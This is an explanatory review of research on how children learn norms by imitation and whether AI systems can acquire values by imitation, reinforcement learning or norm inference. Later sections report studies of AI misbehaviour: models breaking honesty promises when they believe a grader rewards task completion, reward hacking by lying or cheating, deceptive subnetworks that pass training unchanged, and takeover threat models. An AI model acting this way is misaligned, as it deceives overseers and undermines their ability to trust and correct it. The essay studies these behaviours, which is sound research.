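| Children who hear little talk about norms | Reason about norms at much the usual age | Reason about norms later or differently |

*What each view leads one to expect. The test with rewards is Heyes's proposal.*

The evidence on newborns supports Heyes, at least on imitation. In 1977, Meltzoff and Moore reported that newborns copied facial gestures such as sticking out the tongue. Heyes (2024), in *Imitation*, describes a 2016 study that tested 100 newborns at four ages and found no sign of imitation. A later analysis of the whole literature found that a few laboratories tended to get large positive results while most did not. If babies can't imitate at birth, they may have to learn how, for example from adults who copy their expressions.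 But Chudek and Henrich's account does not depend on newborns being able to imitate, so this result does not count against it.

Chudek and Henrich rely on experiments in which infants preferred characters that helped others to characters that hindered them. They take this preference as a sign that norm psychology already operates in infancy. However, an infant could like a helpful character without thinking that people ought to help, and Heyes cites recordings of brain activity suggesting that the preference depends on the same processes that make infants approach or avoid objects.

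The objections of three-year-olds who had seen an action only once are better evidence for an evolved readiness, because nobody had told these children there was a norm. But by age three, children have had time to learn that adults usually approve when a child does things their way. The results from the sorting game and the tea party also fit both views. In the sorting game, children had practised the rule they enforced, so a wrongly placed block both broke a norm and looked unfamiliar. The children at the tea party may already have learned from experience that complying with sentences beginning "we always" brings approval.

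Researchers cannot raise children without norms as an experiment, so the most unusual upbringings in this literature are those of chimpanzees. In a 1993 study by Tomasello and colleagues, chimpanzees raised by people imitated actions on objects better than chimpanzees raised by their mothers, and as well as children aged 18 to 30 months. This supports Heyes's claim that imitation depends heavily on experience, but it is much weaker evidence about norms. Children of that age still mostly leave out useless actions on a puzzle box, so matching them does not mean that the chimpanzees would later overimitate, let alone correct each other.

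Training can also change how adults respond to seeing a movement. When people watch someone move an index finger, the muscles of their own index finger normally become slightly active. After people practised moving their little finger whenever they saw an index finger move, the muscles of the little finger became active instead. If training can change the link between seeing and doing so easily, experience may well have created it, though an inherited link could also be flexible.

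Ordinary differences in upbringing lend some support to Heyes's view of explicit reasoning. Children in China begin to favour people who have helped others at about age 3, compared with age 5 in Germany. In Western families, children whose parents use words like "must" and "should" more often also use them more often themselves. Parents pass on genes as well as words, so this correlation is weak evidence by itself. Chudek and Henrich accept that people learn the content of norms, so they could treat differences in how children talk about norms, including the rural children's preference for orders in the sorting game, as part of that learned content.

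Heyes proposed a more direct experiment. Researchers would reward children for doing the opposite of an adult, then let them watch a puppet that either copied an adult or did something else. If protest comes from surprise and the loss of an expected reward, these children should object when the puppet copies. In 2023, Heyes was still waiting for experiments of this kind. Even if the children clearly objected to copying, the result could be ambiguous, because they might have concluded from the rewards that the rule of the game is to do the opposite, and be enforcing that rule.

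The existing data therefore count against an inborn ability to imitate, but they do not show whether children inherit anything specific to norms. It is also unclear whether children inherit a tendency to overimitate, which, as Heyes notes, may come from early approval for copying. Researchers could test this by recording how often adults in different communities reward children for copying, then testing the same children on a puzzle box. If approval is the cause, Aka children, who start to overimitate late, should have received less of it than children in Brisbane or the Kalahari.

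## Whether human imitation shows that AI can acquire values by imitation

Children pick up a great many norms from the people around them, mostly without anyone listing the rules. AI developers would like their systems to do the same, because nobody can write down everything that people expect of one another. Developers already train language models to predict what people write, so it is tempting to argue from children to models:

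1. People everywhere acquire norms largely by copying others.
2. Developers train AI models to copy people.
3. AI models should therefore acquire human norms, including norms that nobody has stated.

The conclusion follows from the two premises only if copying has the same effect in a model as in a child and later training does not undo that effect. Most of the disagreement is about these unstated assumptions, although the premises also have problems.

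### Whether people acquire norms by copying

Children in every society that psychologists have tested copy other people to some extent, but this doesn't show that copying is their main source of norms. Most of the Aka children who got the gum skipped the useless steps, yet Aka children still acquire the Aka way of life. The American children at the pretend tea party followed norms that a speaker had stated. Two- and three-year-olds protested more about a breach after watching an adult object to it. In Heyes's account, much early norm learning depends on approval. None of this research measured how much of children's knowledge of norms comes from copying, so the claim that they learn norms largely by copying is a guess. Rigoli (2025), in *Cultural Incentive Learning*, remarks that research on human values has neglected the psychological mechanisms by which culture shapes them.

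People can also follow a norm without valuing what it requires. A villager who paints the door blue every spring only to keep the neighbours' help with the harvest may stop as soon as the neighbours stop checking, while someone who values the custom will carry on. Puzzle-box experiments show what children do, and sometimes what they think others should do. They show much less about what children care about, which matters more for an AI system that will act where nobody can check it.

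Some researchers in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend, nevertheless think human development is the best evidence we have about how a mind comes to hold good values. Our genes cannot contain a description of a person's own mother or children, yet most people come to care about their families. Something in how people learn must turn a few crude inborn rewards into attachments to particular people. If researchers understood that process, they might be able to reproduce it in AI systems.

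Sceptics answer that people treat each other well partly because they have similar amounts of power, and that a machine much stronger than everyone else would be in a different position. They point out that people often treat animals badly. The hopeful researchers reply that many parents are devoted to children who are wholly in their power, and that some people give up meat for the sake of animals. They also compare human values to bird flight. No bird can lift a ton, but the principles that keep birds in the air also work for aircraft, and engineers could use them without repeating the evolution of birds.

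This is a good reason to study how people form values, but it gives little support to the argument that AI can acquire values by imitation, because the process it describes starts from rewards and experience. If inborn rewards turn a child's experience into affection, a model that copies affectionate text without those rewards may not acquire the affection.

### What AI models copy

Developers do train language models to copy people during pretraining, but they then train them further in other ways. In *Foom & Doom 2*, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes (2025) estimates that imitation accounts for about 99 percent of what current language models do competently. He illustrates this with guesses about how often a model would correctly produce a difficult mathematical proof when asked.

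| Stage | Chance of a correct proof | Gain in doublings |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10⁻⁵⁰ | |
| After pretraining | 0.1% | 156 |
| After training on human or AI feedback | 1% | 3 |
| After training on tasks with checkable answers | 30% | 5 |

*Illustrative guesses from Byrnes. The right-hand column, calculated from them, shows how many times the chance doubled at each stage.*

Pretraining accounts for 156 of the 164 doublings, or 95 percent. But someone using the model would mostly notice the last stage, which raises its success rate from 1 percent to 30 percent. Later training can therefore change a model's behaviour a great deal even if it adds little to what the model learned from people. Byrnes expects his rule of thumb to fail if developers greatly expand that training.

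Models in pretraining also copy text rather than conduct. A child at a bakery sees dozens of people wait their turn, and hardly any of them will write about it. But people do write when somebody pushes in, so complaints, advice columns and novels may reveal a norm that nobody has written down as a rule. Nobody knows how much of a culture's unstated norms gets into text this way. The text also includes a lot of fiction, which can be a poor guide to how people behave.

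Yiu, Kosoy and Gopnik (2023), in *Transmission Versus Truth, Imitation Versus Innovation*, compare language models to writing, print and libraries, which pass on what people already know. They distinguish transmission, which preserves a belief or practice whether or not it is right, from processes such as perception and causal inference, which test beliefs against the world. Overimitation is one of their examples of a conflict between the two. It may help a community pass on complicated actions accurately, but what the child learns is not based on a causal understanding that new evidence could correct. They argue that a language model's training objective is not designed to find out what is true.

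They illustrated the difference by asking people and models how to draw a circle without a compass, among other problems. The useful object was a round-bottomed teapot, and the tempting one was a ruler, which people associate with compasses. Children aged 3 to 7 chose the useful object 85 percent of the time, and GPT-4, the best of the models, did so 76 percent of the time. The models of 2023 are long out of date, so these scores do not show what current systems can do, but the distinction between transmission and truth does not depend on the scores.

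It also weakens the argument about norms less than it might seem. The proper side of the road to drive on depends only on what people in the country do, so a faithful copy of the practice is correct. Difficulties arise when people must apply a norm to a case that its followers did not foresee. In a 2016 experiment by Keupp and others, children copied a useless action less when it would destroy someone's property, so they were not simply passing on what they saw. Yiu and colleagues left open whether large models are similarly selective in what they copy.

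Models can also pick up traits that do not appear in their training data, which might seem to support the claim about unstated norms. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Subliminal Learning*, instructed a language model to love owls and had it write lists of numbers. They filtered out everything except numbers and trained a fresh copy of the original model on the lists. That copy named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60 percent of the time, up from 12 percent before the training.

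The effect generally failed when the two models had different starting points. A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose that the teacher and the student begin with identical parameters, and that the trait shifts the teacher's parameters by a small amount Δ. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about JΔ, where J records how much each output changes when each parameter changes. One small training step towards the teacher's outputs moves the student's parameters by ηJᵀJΔ, where η is the size of the step. The overlap between this movement and the original shift is:

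Δ · ηJᵀJΔ = η‖JΔ‖² ≥ 0

A square cannot be negative, so the student never moves away from the teacher's trait, whatever the training data is about. A student that starts with different parameters has a different J, so the guarantee no longer holds. People and language models have no parameters in common, so this mechanism can't transfer a person's unstated norms to a model. It could transfer one model's traits, good or bad, to other models built from the same base.

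### Inferring values from behaviour

Developers can also try to learn what people value instead of copying what they do. Inverse reinforcement learning looks for the rewards that would explain a person's behaviour. In a common version, the reward r for a situation s is a weighted sum of its features:

r(s) = w₁f₁(s) + w₂f₂(s) + …

Each f is a feature, such as whether there is an onion in the pot, and each w is how much the person values it. The method assumes that people are more likely to take a course of action τ if its total reward is higher:

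P(τ | w) = exp(Σ r(s)) / Z

The sum runs over the situations in τ, and Z makes the probabilities of all possible courses of action add up to 1. The system then searches for the weights that make the observed behaviour most likely.

In an invented example, a cook can put each onion in her own pot or give it to a neighbour, and she gives away one in five. She is four times as likely to keep an onion as to give it away, so the reward for keeping must be higher by ln 4, or about 1.39. For a cook who gives away two in five, the difference is ln 1.5, or about 0.41. Behavioural cloning would reproduce these proportions in the same kitchen, but a system that has inferred the weights can also work out what each cook would do in a different kitchen.

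Oliveira, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Culturally-attuned AI*, used inverse reinforcement learning to teach AI agents how altruistic two cultural groups were. They recruited 300 adults in the United States, 190 who identified as White and 110 who identified as Latino, to play a simplified version of the video game *Overcooked*. Each participant had 60 seconds to make as many onion soups as possible in one half of a kitchen. In the other half, a second player had to walk much farther for onions and kept calling for help. Participants didn't know that this player was a computer program. Participants could help by leaving an onion on a bridge between the two halves, but this took time away from making their own soups.

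In the first round, Latino participants shared an average of 0.24 onions per soup and White participants 0.14. This difference was statistically significant, and the researchers had predicted it from earlier research on collectivism. However, the groups overlapped heavily (the standard deviations were 0.28 and 0.21), and the difference was not significant in the third round. In the second round, participants had played on the harder side of the kitchen. Those who received help there shared significantly more afterwards, while those who received none hardly changed. A player's willingness to share therefore depended partly on whether they had just been helped, as well as on any lasting cultural value.

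The researchers inferred a reward function from each group's play. To measure how altruistic it was, they calculated the average reward for a typical sequence of moves:

ART(τ) = (1/n) Σ norm(r(t))

Here n is the number of steps in the sequence, r(t) is the inferred reward at step t, and norm rescales the rewards to a common range. The Sharing Ratio is the average for a sharing sequence divided by the average for a cooking sequence. The agent trained on Latino players had a higher ratio than the agent trained on White players. Both ratios fell between those of two other agents, one trained on players who shared every onion and the other on players who shared none.

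The difference persisted when the researchers rearranged the kitchen in six ways without retraining the agents. They also gave the agents an unrelated problem, in which an agent with a regular income could keep its money or donate one unit at a time to a poorer agent. The agent trained on Latino players donated more often. Agents also tended to give more when they had plenty and the other agent had little.

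This goes well beyond copying, because the donation problem has no kitchen or onions. But it is weak evidence that the agents acquired anyone's values. Oliveira and colleagues did not test people on the donation problem, so they could not check whether Latino participants would donate more. They acknowledge that the agents would be culturally misaligned if people behaved differently.

The researchers also chose the features themselves, including whether the other player had an onion. To apply the results to money, they manually matched "other agent has onion" to "other agent has the resource". The system had to learn how much people cared about the other player's supplies, but it did not have to discover that people might care about them. That is a serious limitation for unstated norms, because a designer may never think of the feature that matters.

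Average behaviour is also an imperfect measure of a group's values, since people do not always do what they think is right. An agent trained on their behaviour would learn to value their lapses too. Oliveira and colleagues warn that an agent could acquire a community's prejudices in the same way, and suggest filtering what it learns and does. But someone would have to decide what to filter out, and that would require some of the explicit rules that learning by observation was supposed to replace.

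### Why people copy

Even if a model copied people perfectly, its imitation would have a different cause from human imitation. Byrnes argues that people imitate others because they want to, whereas pretraining turns observations directly into behaviour. If the next letter in a training text is "a", training makes the model more likely to produce "a" in that context. Someone watching a skateboarder, by contrast, can predict how the skateboarder's legs will move without moving their own legs the same way. To copy the skateboarder, they need a conscious or unconscious motive, which Byrnes traces to reward signals in the brain. People are more likely to take up skateboarding if someone they admire does it, and less likely if someone they despise does.

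The research on overimitation fits this account only partly. Children copied more closely after watching a cartoon about being left out, and less when an adult turned her back on them. Yet they also copied an adult who had just torn up someone's picture. The children may have had another motive, such as wanting the marble. Byrnes allows for unconscious and indirect motives, so it is hard to think of an observation that would refute the claim.

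Byrnes also gives the example of seeing a man queue and get an ice cream. Someone with no social drives would learn that queuing is possible and leads to ice cream, but would feel no obligation to queue. Most people are motivated to fit in, so they also learn something about how one ought to behave. Three-year-olds seem to do the same when they see an action once and then object to someone who does it differently.

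In *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa*, Byrnes attributes much of this motivation to what he calls Approval Reward, a proposed part of the brain's reward system that makes other people's approval pleasant and their disapproval unpleasant. It also responds to approval we only imagine, which is why people take pride in following norms when nobody is watching. He argues that secretly rewarding a robot whenever it followed a rule would not have this effect, and that the robot would instead learn to want people to notice it following the rule. Approval Reward is still a hypothesis, but it could explain why many children go on copying useless actions when they are alone.

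Children might instead absorb some of their culture through exposure, much as they pick up grammar, without any particular motive to copy. If they acquired kindness this way, they would be more like a pretrained model. But people in every society also know how to be unkind, so exposure to kind behaviour does not fully explain why they so often choose to be kind.

The difference in motives invalidates the inference from children to models, but it does not show that models lack human norms. Byrnes thinks pretraining makes current language models safer than systems trained by reinforcement alone. People who behave kindly in the training text usually don't turn on others as soon as circumstances change, and a model that copies them will usually behave the same way. He accepts that language models show some of the behaviour typical of Approval Reward because they imitate people who have it. Some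 pessimists reply that this behaviour is fake or fragile and will break down as models become more powerful. Byrnes takes no side, because he expects that the most dangerous systems will not imitate human text at all.

If Byrnes is right about pretrained models, their good behaviour comes from the text they are trained on and how they learn from it, so experiments on why children copy are largely irrelevant.

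### How safe a good imitation would be

Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, argue that imitation learning probably doesn't threaten human survival, and their argument doesn't rely on child development. They argue that no person has ever gained total control over humanity, and that very few people would accept human extinction if they did. An AI system that took control and let humanity die out would therefore be an extremely poor imitation of a person. A sufficiently advanced imitation learner should imitate people well, so it probably wouldn't do this.

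Cohen and Hutter then answer six arguments to the contrary. One, which they attribute to David Krueger, is that "achieve this goal" is often a simpler idea than "achieve this goal as a person would". A model might therefore learn the goal from human behaviour and pursue it by the most effective means, which could include seizing control. In terms of the puzzle-box experiments, it would emulate people instead of imitating them. Cohen and Hutter reply that a model has to explain all of its training data, and that it would be clumsy to explain the data by supposing that people act like people in most situations and like perfect planners in a few. They add that even very careful human work looks nothing like taking over the world to guarantee a result, so an advanced model should be able to tell the two apart.

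Another argument is that part of a neural network might develop a goal of its own, imitate people during training so that training would not change it, and pursue its goal later. Cohen and Hutter answer that this deceptive part's only useful job during training would be to approve the output of whatever part does the imitating. A component that always approved would do equally well. Training adjusts the network to imitate better, so it should gradually remove a deceptive part that contributes nothing more. They concede that this reply depends on how developers build the network and is not conclusive.

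Their main argument has a gap, however. No one has gained total control over humanity, but no one has had the means to, so records of human behaviour can't show what people would do with that much power. Some might well use it to dominate everyone else. The claim that very few would accept extinction is more secure, but people could lose their freedom without dying out. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, from the research organisation LawZero, warns that AI systems with human-like drives and superhuman capabilities could be dangerous, and a faithful copy of a person might well have such drives.

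Cohen and Hutter's best response is that a pure imitator would copy human limitations too. They consider a model that continues a story about a superintelligent machine taking over the world. No human knows how to carry out such a takeover, so a human author could describe it only in outline, and a model that imitated the author couldn't supply a working plan either. The danger therefore depends on a system keeping the drives of the people it copies while exceeding their abilities.

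Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2022), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, proved a more formal result about an imitator that can ask its demonstrator what to do. If an event would have been unlikely with the demonstrator acting throughout, its probability when the imitator acts instead has an upper limit. The imitator also asks for help less and less often. The result is strong reassurance for anyone who trusts the demonstrator, but it offers no protection against harmful things that the demonstrator does regularly.

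A general tendency to copy affects how faithfully values pass from one learner to the next, but it doesn't make those values good. Sanctions can sustain a harmful norm as easily as a helpful one, and societies differ over even basic matters, such as whether to share with a stranger. A model that acquired "human norms" would have acquired many incompatible ones, and its developers would still have to choose between them.

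### What reinforcement learning changes

After pretraining, developers usually train a language model by reinforcement learning. The model attempts tasks, a grader scores the results, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The grader may be a program, such as one that checks whether computer code passes its tests. This stage rewards whatever scores well, whether or not a person would have done it.

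Byrnes thinks that this makes pretraining less reassuring. Training on human feedback rewards kind behaviour, whether the kindness is lasting or would end when an opportunity arose. Training on tasks with checkable answers rewards success, even by lying or cheating if the grader doesn't notice. He therefore expects the proportion of untrustworthy behaviour to rise, although he offers this as an informal picture and did not measure it.

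In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested for reward-seeking, a related possibility in which models learn to do whatever they believe the grader rewards. Reward-seeking is hard to detect because a model's behavior, like a puzzle-box score, is ambiguous. Graders usually reward what developers intend, so a reward-seeking model and a well-behaved one do the same things.

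The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, separated the two by changing what a model believed. They trained two copies of the same model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded finishing a task at any cost while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. Each copy then had to choose between keeping a promise of honesty to a supervisor and breaking it to complete a coding task.

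They tested an early and a late version of OpenAI's o3 model, saved at different points in a reinforcement learning run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. For each version, they could compare the two copies by the gap in log-odds:

gap = logit(p₁) − logit(p₂), where logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p))

Here p₁ is how often the model broke its promise when it believed the grader rewarded finishing the task, and p₂ is how often it did so when it believed the grader rewarded honesty.

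| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing | Grader rewards honesty | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

*How often each version broke its promise, from Højmark and colleagues. The gaps are calculated from the rounded percentages.*

Believing that the grader rewarded finishing the task roughly doubled the early version's odds of breaking its promise. The same belief multiplied the late version's odds by almost 70, raising its rate of promise-breaking from 9 percent to 87 percent. The late version's honesty depended heavily on what it thought would earn a high score, but someone who saw only the 9 percent might conclude that it had acquired a norm of keeping promises.

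Højmark and colleagues found a similar trend in harmless choices of programming style, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the model increasingly chose the grader's preferred style over that of users or OpenAI's leadership as training went on. When the conflict in the documents was between two other authorities, its choices changed comparatively little. Reinforcement learning had therefore made the model more responsive to the grader in particular, not just to any newly learned preference.

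The trend was stronger in some evaluations than in others, and the researchers could not rule out that some unnoticed feature of the documents favoured one side. The results also come from unfinished versions of one model, so they do not show how a released model with safety training would behave. But they are direct evidence that further training can change what a model's good behaviour depends on, even when pretraining has given it many examples of human honesty to copy.

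Children often copy more when the demonstrator is present, so ordinary human norm-following depends partly on other people's approval. But Approval Reward, if it exists, would lead people to keep following a norm when nobody is watching. Højmark and colleagues argue that when no grader is present, nothing makes a reward-seeking model behave as its developers intend.

Developers try to preserve what a model learned from people by penalising it for straying too far from its pretrained version. In effect, they train it to maximise:

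average reward − β × KL(π ‖ π₀)

The Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL) measures how far the new model's behaviour (π) departs from the pretrained model's (π₀), and β sets the size of the penalty. Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2025) argue in *RL, but don’t do anything I wouldn’t do* that this penalty does not reliably control an advanced system when the pretrained model only predicts what a trusted person would do.

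Suppose, for example, that a trusted accountant would never forge a signature. If π₀ were her true behaviour, forgery would have a probability of zero and the penalty for it would be infinite. But a model's predictions of what she would do in an unfamiliar situation are uncertain, so it might give forgery a probability of 1 in 1,000. Forging every time would then produce a divergence of only ln 1,000, or about 6.9. With β set to 1, forging would score higher overall whenever it added more than about 6.9 points of reward.

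Cohen and Hutter think that the risk of extinction from imitation learners is small, but that systems trained to be as competent as possible over the long term could be dangerous. They want regulators to treat the two differently. Cohen and colleagues point out that all the leading language models now go through reinforcement learning, so the safety argument applies most directly to models that have only been pretrained, which most people don't use.

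Children also get continual correction from people who have to live with them. If a child sorts blocks the wrong way, a playmate may step in within seconds. A grader can penalise a model, but only for breaches that the grader's designers thought to check. *AI alignment is a human problem* (Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues) points out that social norms and institutions do not yet constrain AI systems as they constrain people. *The SocialAI School* (Kovač, Portelas and colleagues, 2023) argues that AI researchers should study the abilities children use to enter a culture, including sharing attention with others and seeing things from their point of view. It counts imitation among these abilities, alongside communication and the help that adults gradually withdraw as a child improves.

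## Tests of whether AI agents can tell norms from habits

A language model that waits its turn in a simulated queue may only be repeating what it has read about queues. To test whether a model can learn a norm from those around it, researchers invent rules that it has never read about and couldn't work out from their usefulness, such as starting every message with the word "gramblix", and program other agents to enforce them. To do well, a model needs what researchers call normative competence, the ability to work out from interaction which behaviours a community enforces and to act accordingly.

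### Why the tests use silly rules

Many real norms look pointless to an outsider. *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield, 2018) calls an enforced rule "silly" if following it gives nobody else a direct material benefit. A dress code is silly in this sense. A rule to drive on the right is not silly, even though a rule to drive on the left would work as well, because someone who breaks it may kill another driver.

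The main example is arrow-making among the Awá, hunter-gatherers in Brazil. Awá men spend four or more hours a day making and repairing arrows. They smoke every part over a fire, including the feathers, use only dark feathers, and keep the arrows warm. On nine foraging trips, they carried 402 arrows and used nine. An AI system that inferred the purpose of an arrow from watching them might well skip smoking the feathers, which doesn't seem to make the arrow work better.

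One man makes arrows that are much longer than the others' and have bright feathers. The other villagers mock him, and he is the only man who does not socialise with them. Their reaction is good evidence that the usual way of making arrows is a norm, which an observer could not be sure of from watching the other men work. A system that copied everything would keep the smoked feathers, but it would also reproduce any personal habit that nobody cared about. To tell norms from habits, it has to pay attention to how people respond.

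Silly rules may also help to hold a group together. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simulated groups of 100 agents, some of whom always punished rule-breaking while the rest never did. Agents benefited from belonging to a group only if enough members punished, so they kept estimating how many did, and left if the estimate fell too low. Silly rules gave them extra chances to observe whether members punished. Groups with many silly rules were more likely to survive when members mistakenly thought too few punished, and broke up sooner when punishment really had declined. But this worked only if silly rules were easy to uphold, and groups with many of them collapsed when upholding them was a greater burden.

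Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2020), in *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement*, found another possible benefit. Their agents learned by trial and error to gather 24 kinds of berry, one of them poisonous. The poison took effect only after 100 steps, so agents had trouble connecting it with the berry. In some groups, an agent that ate the poisonous berry changed colour, and others earned points by punishing it. In other groups, a harmless berry was taboo as well. Agents in these groups had more practice at punishing, and learned to punish and to comply faster and more reliably. They also did better overall, but only in the middle of training.

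The designers supplied the rules in both simulations, so neither explains why human societies have dress codes, but the simulations give developers a reason not to dismiss such rules as noise.

Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality*, also regard norms as largely arbitrary in content and maintained by sanctions. They propose that people behave much as language models do, by completing patterns. In effect, a person works out what someone like them does in a situation like this one. If that is right, a model could become competent with norms by completing patterns, as long as those patterns included which behaviours bring sanctions.

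### An older problem with imitation

Engineers met a similar problem before anyone tested language models on invented norms. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes a model that learns to drive by copying a person, using images of the road and the dashboard. A light on the dashboard comes on whenever the driver brakes. The model can predict the recorded braking very well from the light alone, but when it drives, it brakes only if the light is already on. If the dashboard is covered during training, the model has to learn to brake for pedestrians.

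This is called causal confusion, in which the model relies on something that accompanies the demonstrator's action but doesn't cause it. Extra information can therefore make an imitator perform worse. In a driving experiment that de Haan and colleagues cite, one model received images of the road and another also received the car's past positions. The second predicted recorded driving better but had almost twice as many collisions when it drove. Follow-up work, such as *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020), focused on models that rely on the previous action to predict the next one.

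More recordings of the same kind may not solve the problem, because the light and the braking always occur together. De Haan and his co-authors instead proposed intervening, for example by switching the light on and seeing whether the driver brakes. If asking the driver is impractical, the system can try different guesses about the causes and see which leads to good driving.

A newcomer to a community can often tell a norm from a habit in a similar way, by leaving out one of the behaviours and seeing whether anyone objects. Watching alone may not reveal which behaviour matters if everyone who follows the norm also has the habit.

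### Inferring a norm from behaviour and sanctions

Oldenburg and Tan (2024), in *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction*, built agents that infer norms with Bayes' rule, which Buchsbaum and her colleagues used to model how children learn from demonstrations. The learner assumes that other agents pursue their own interests within a shared set of norms. If an agent walks past apples it could easily have eaten, the learner suspects a rule against eating them. It updates its belief in each possible norm separately, according to how likely the observed actions would be if that norm existed.

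Their experiments had no sanctions, but they point out that a sanction is evidence that a norm exists as well as a reason to obey it. The calculation can include this evidence as another factor, the probability of the observed response if the norm exists.

In an invented example, a newcomer joins an online forum where members tend to open messages with a greeting and add a star. The newcomer gives each behaviour a 50 percent chance of being a norm. Members include a behaviour in 95 percent of messages if it is a norm and 80 percent if it is only a habit. Other members ignore 90 percent of messages that break a norm and 5 percent of those that don't.

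The newcomer first reads five messages, each with a greeting and a star. This multiplies both the odds that the greeting is a norm and the odds that the star is by (0.95 / 0.80)⁵, or about 2.4, which raises both probabilities to 70 percent. The newcomer then posts a message with a greeting but no star, and gets a reply. The chance of a reply was 10 percent if stars are a norm and 95 percent if they aren't, so the odds that the star is a norm fall to 2.4 × 0.10 / 0.95, or about 0.25. Finally, the newcomer posts a message with a star but no greeting, and nobody replies.

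| Evidence so far | Greeting is a norm | Star is a norm |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 50% |
| Five messages with both | 70% | 70% |
| Reply to a message without a star | 70% | 20% |
| No reply to a message without a greeting | 98% | 20% |

*The newcomer's beliefs in the invented example.*

If the newcomer had put both a greeting and a star in every message, it would have got replies 95 percent of the time whichever behaviours were norms, so the replies would not have shown it which ones were. An agent that copies everything can therefore get along well in a community for a long time without learning what the community enforces.

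Without sanctions, Oldenburg and Tan's learner picked up too many norms. It watched three experienced agents follow five of 68 possible norms in an environment with apple fields and a river. Within 300 steps, it had learned 83 percent of the real norms, but only 32 percent of the norms it had accepted were real. Some of the false ones overlapped with real ones, such as a slightly different limit on pollution. Others came from coincidence. Because the agents regularly cleaned the river, the learner never saw anyone move while it was very dirty, and inferred that moving then was forbidden.

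### Copying habits in a debate

*Reading the Room* (Wynn, Satija and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models make the same kind of mistake. A newcomer, the small model Gemma 3 4B, answered difficult multiple-choice questions and could improve its answers by discussing the questions with two background agents, both running on GPT-5 nano. These agents followed a hidden norm and shared their reasoning only if the newcomer's last message had followed it too. Otherwise they answered "No response."

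The researchers made up 48 norms, such as including a lightning-bolt emoji, writing exactly three paragraphs, or replacing "and" with "drendal". The newcomer worked through 50 questions, with three rounds of discussion on each. It mostly watched the others at first and mostly took part later.

Newcomers that had only a memory of the last ten discussions seldom followed the norm, even when the researchers used a Claude Sonnet model. However, the instructions did not mention any norm. The newcomers were told only to find constructive ways to restart the discussion if others were unwilling to engage, so a newcomer might reasonably have responded to silence by explaining its answer more fully.

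Wynn and colleagues then added a normative module, a separate model that edited the newcomer's messages before it sent them. They compared four designs:

- Direct Edit rewrote the message to match the background agents' past messages, without stating a rule.
- Infer + Edit wrote a description of the norm from those messages, then applied it.
- Contrastive also used newcomer messages that had met with refusal, and looked for what was missing from them.
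- Theory of Mind estimated what each background agent believed the norm was and whether that agent was enforcing it.

The modules helped considerably, but the results depended on the model. Newcomers followed the norm an average of 69 percent of the time with Gemma 4 31B, 36 percent with Qwen3 8B and 35 percent with GPT-5 nano. Direct Edit was the best design, at 61 percent.

These scores reflect more than norm learning. Norms that required one small insertion were much easier than norms that required using a word an exact number of times, and a model might fail at the exact count even after working out the rule. With Direct Edit, Qwen3 8B followed a norm of starting messages with "gramblix" 62 percent of the time, but followed a norm of starting them with "zorbax" less than 2 percent of the time. The two rules have the same form, so a general ability to infer norms can't explain the difference.

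Next, the researchers gave individual background agents habits that nobody enforced. In one community, the norm was to include a lightning bolt, and the habits were to include a star, the word "side" and the invented word "velmish". The newcomers often copied the habits, in many cases more often than they followed the norm. Those that followed the norm best also tended to copy the most habits. Newcomers using the two modules that drew on information about sanctions, Contrastive and Theory of Mind, copied habits less often but still did so.

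Copying alone is weak evidence that the models could not tell norms from habits. An extra star did the newcomer no harm, while leaving out a required one meant losing the whole discussion. As with the poisonous root, copying an easy step is sensible if there is even a small chance that it matters. The instructions for Direct Edit also told the model to make messages consistent with the patterns in past conversations, so copying habits was part of its task. A newcomer might also use an ordinary word like "side" by chance.

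The modules' written descriptions give clearer evidence that they treated habits as rules. In the lightning-bolt community, a Theory of Mind module's description also listed the star, "side" and "velmish" as required. In another community, where the norm was to include a star, a Contrastive module's description omitted the star and listed "velmish" as required for everyone. A module that was only being cautious could have kept the extra behaviours but marked them as uncertain.

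### Costly habits and a limit of 200 words

Wynn and colleagues then limited the newcomer to 200 words and told both it and its module about the limit. They also gave the background agents long-winded habits, such as opening with a Shakespearean sonnet or a run of alliterative sentences from A to Z, so copying them would use up much of the limit. A competent newcomer should have dropped these habits and kept the norm. Instead, accuracy and norm-following fell steeply with nearly all modules and models. With Gemma 4 31B, the best model in the earlier tests, both fell by more than half. The researchers concluded that the models had been imitating indiscriminately.

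They contrast this with the children in Keupp's 2016 experiment, who copied less when copying would damage a valuable object. But other children copied even when it made them lose a race or some stickers. The newcomer also faced a different kind of problem from the children in Keupp's experiment, since it had to foresee that a sonnet would leave too little room for its answer.

The word limit might explain some of the fall. A sonnet is about 110 words, and 26 sentences of five words come to 130. A newcomer that copied either would have 70 to 90 words left for its reasoning, its answer and the norm, so continued copying could easily have produced the result. But a strict limit could also hurt a newcomer that copied nothing, by cutting off its answer or a required final word, for example. The limit is less likely to be the whole explanation because the newcomer was already asked to use fewer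 than 200 words in the standard instructions that Wynn and colleagues print. If the same instructions applied in the earlier tests, the limit was not entirely new.

Long-winded habits could also do harm even if no agent copies them, because they lengthen the background agents' messages. A module then has to find one emoji among sonnets and checklists. If it misses the norm, the newcomer loses access to the discussion and becomes less accurate.

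To separate these explanations, researchers would need to test the limit and the costly habits separately and together. Suppose newcomers followed the norm 70 percent of the time with neither, 65 percent with only the limit, and 30 percent with both. The limit alone would then account for 5 of the 40 percentage points lost. Wynn and colleagues report no test of the limit without the costly habits.

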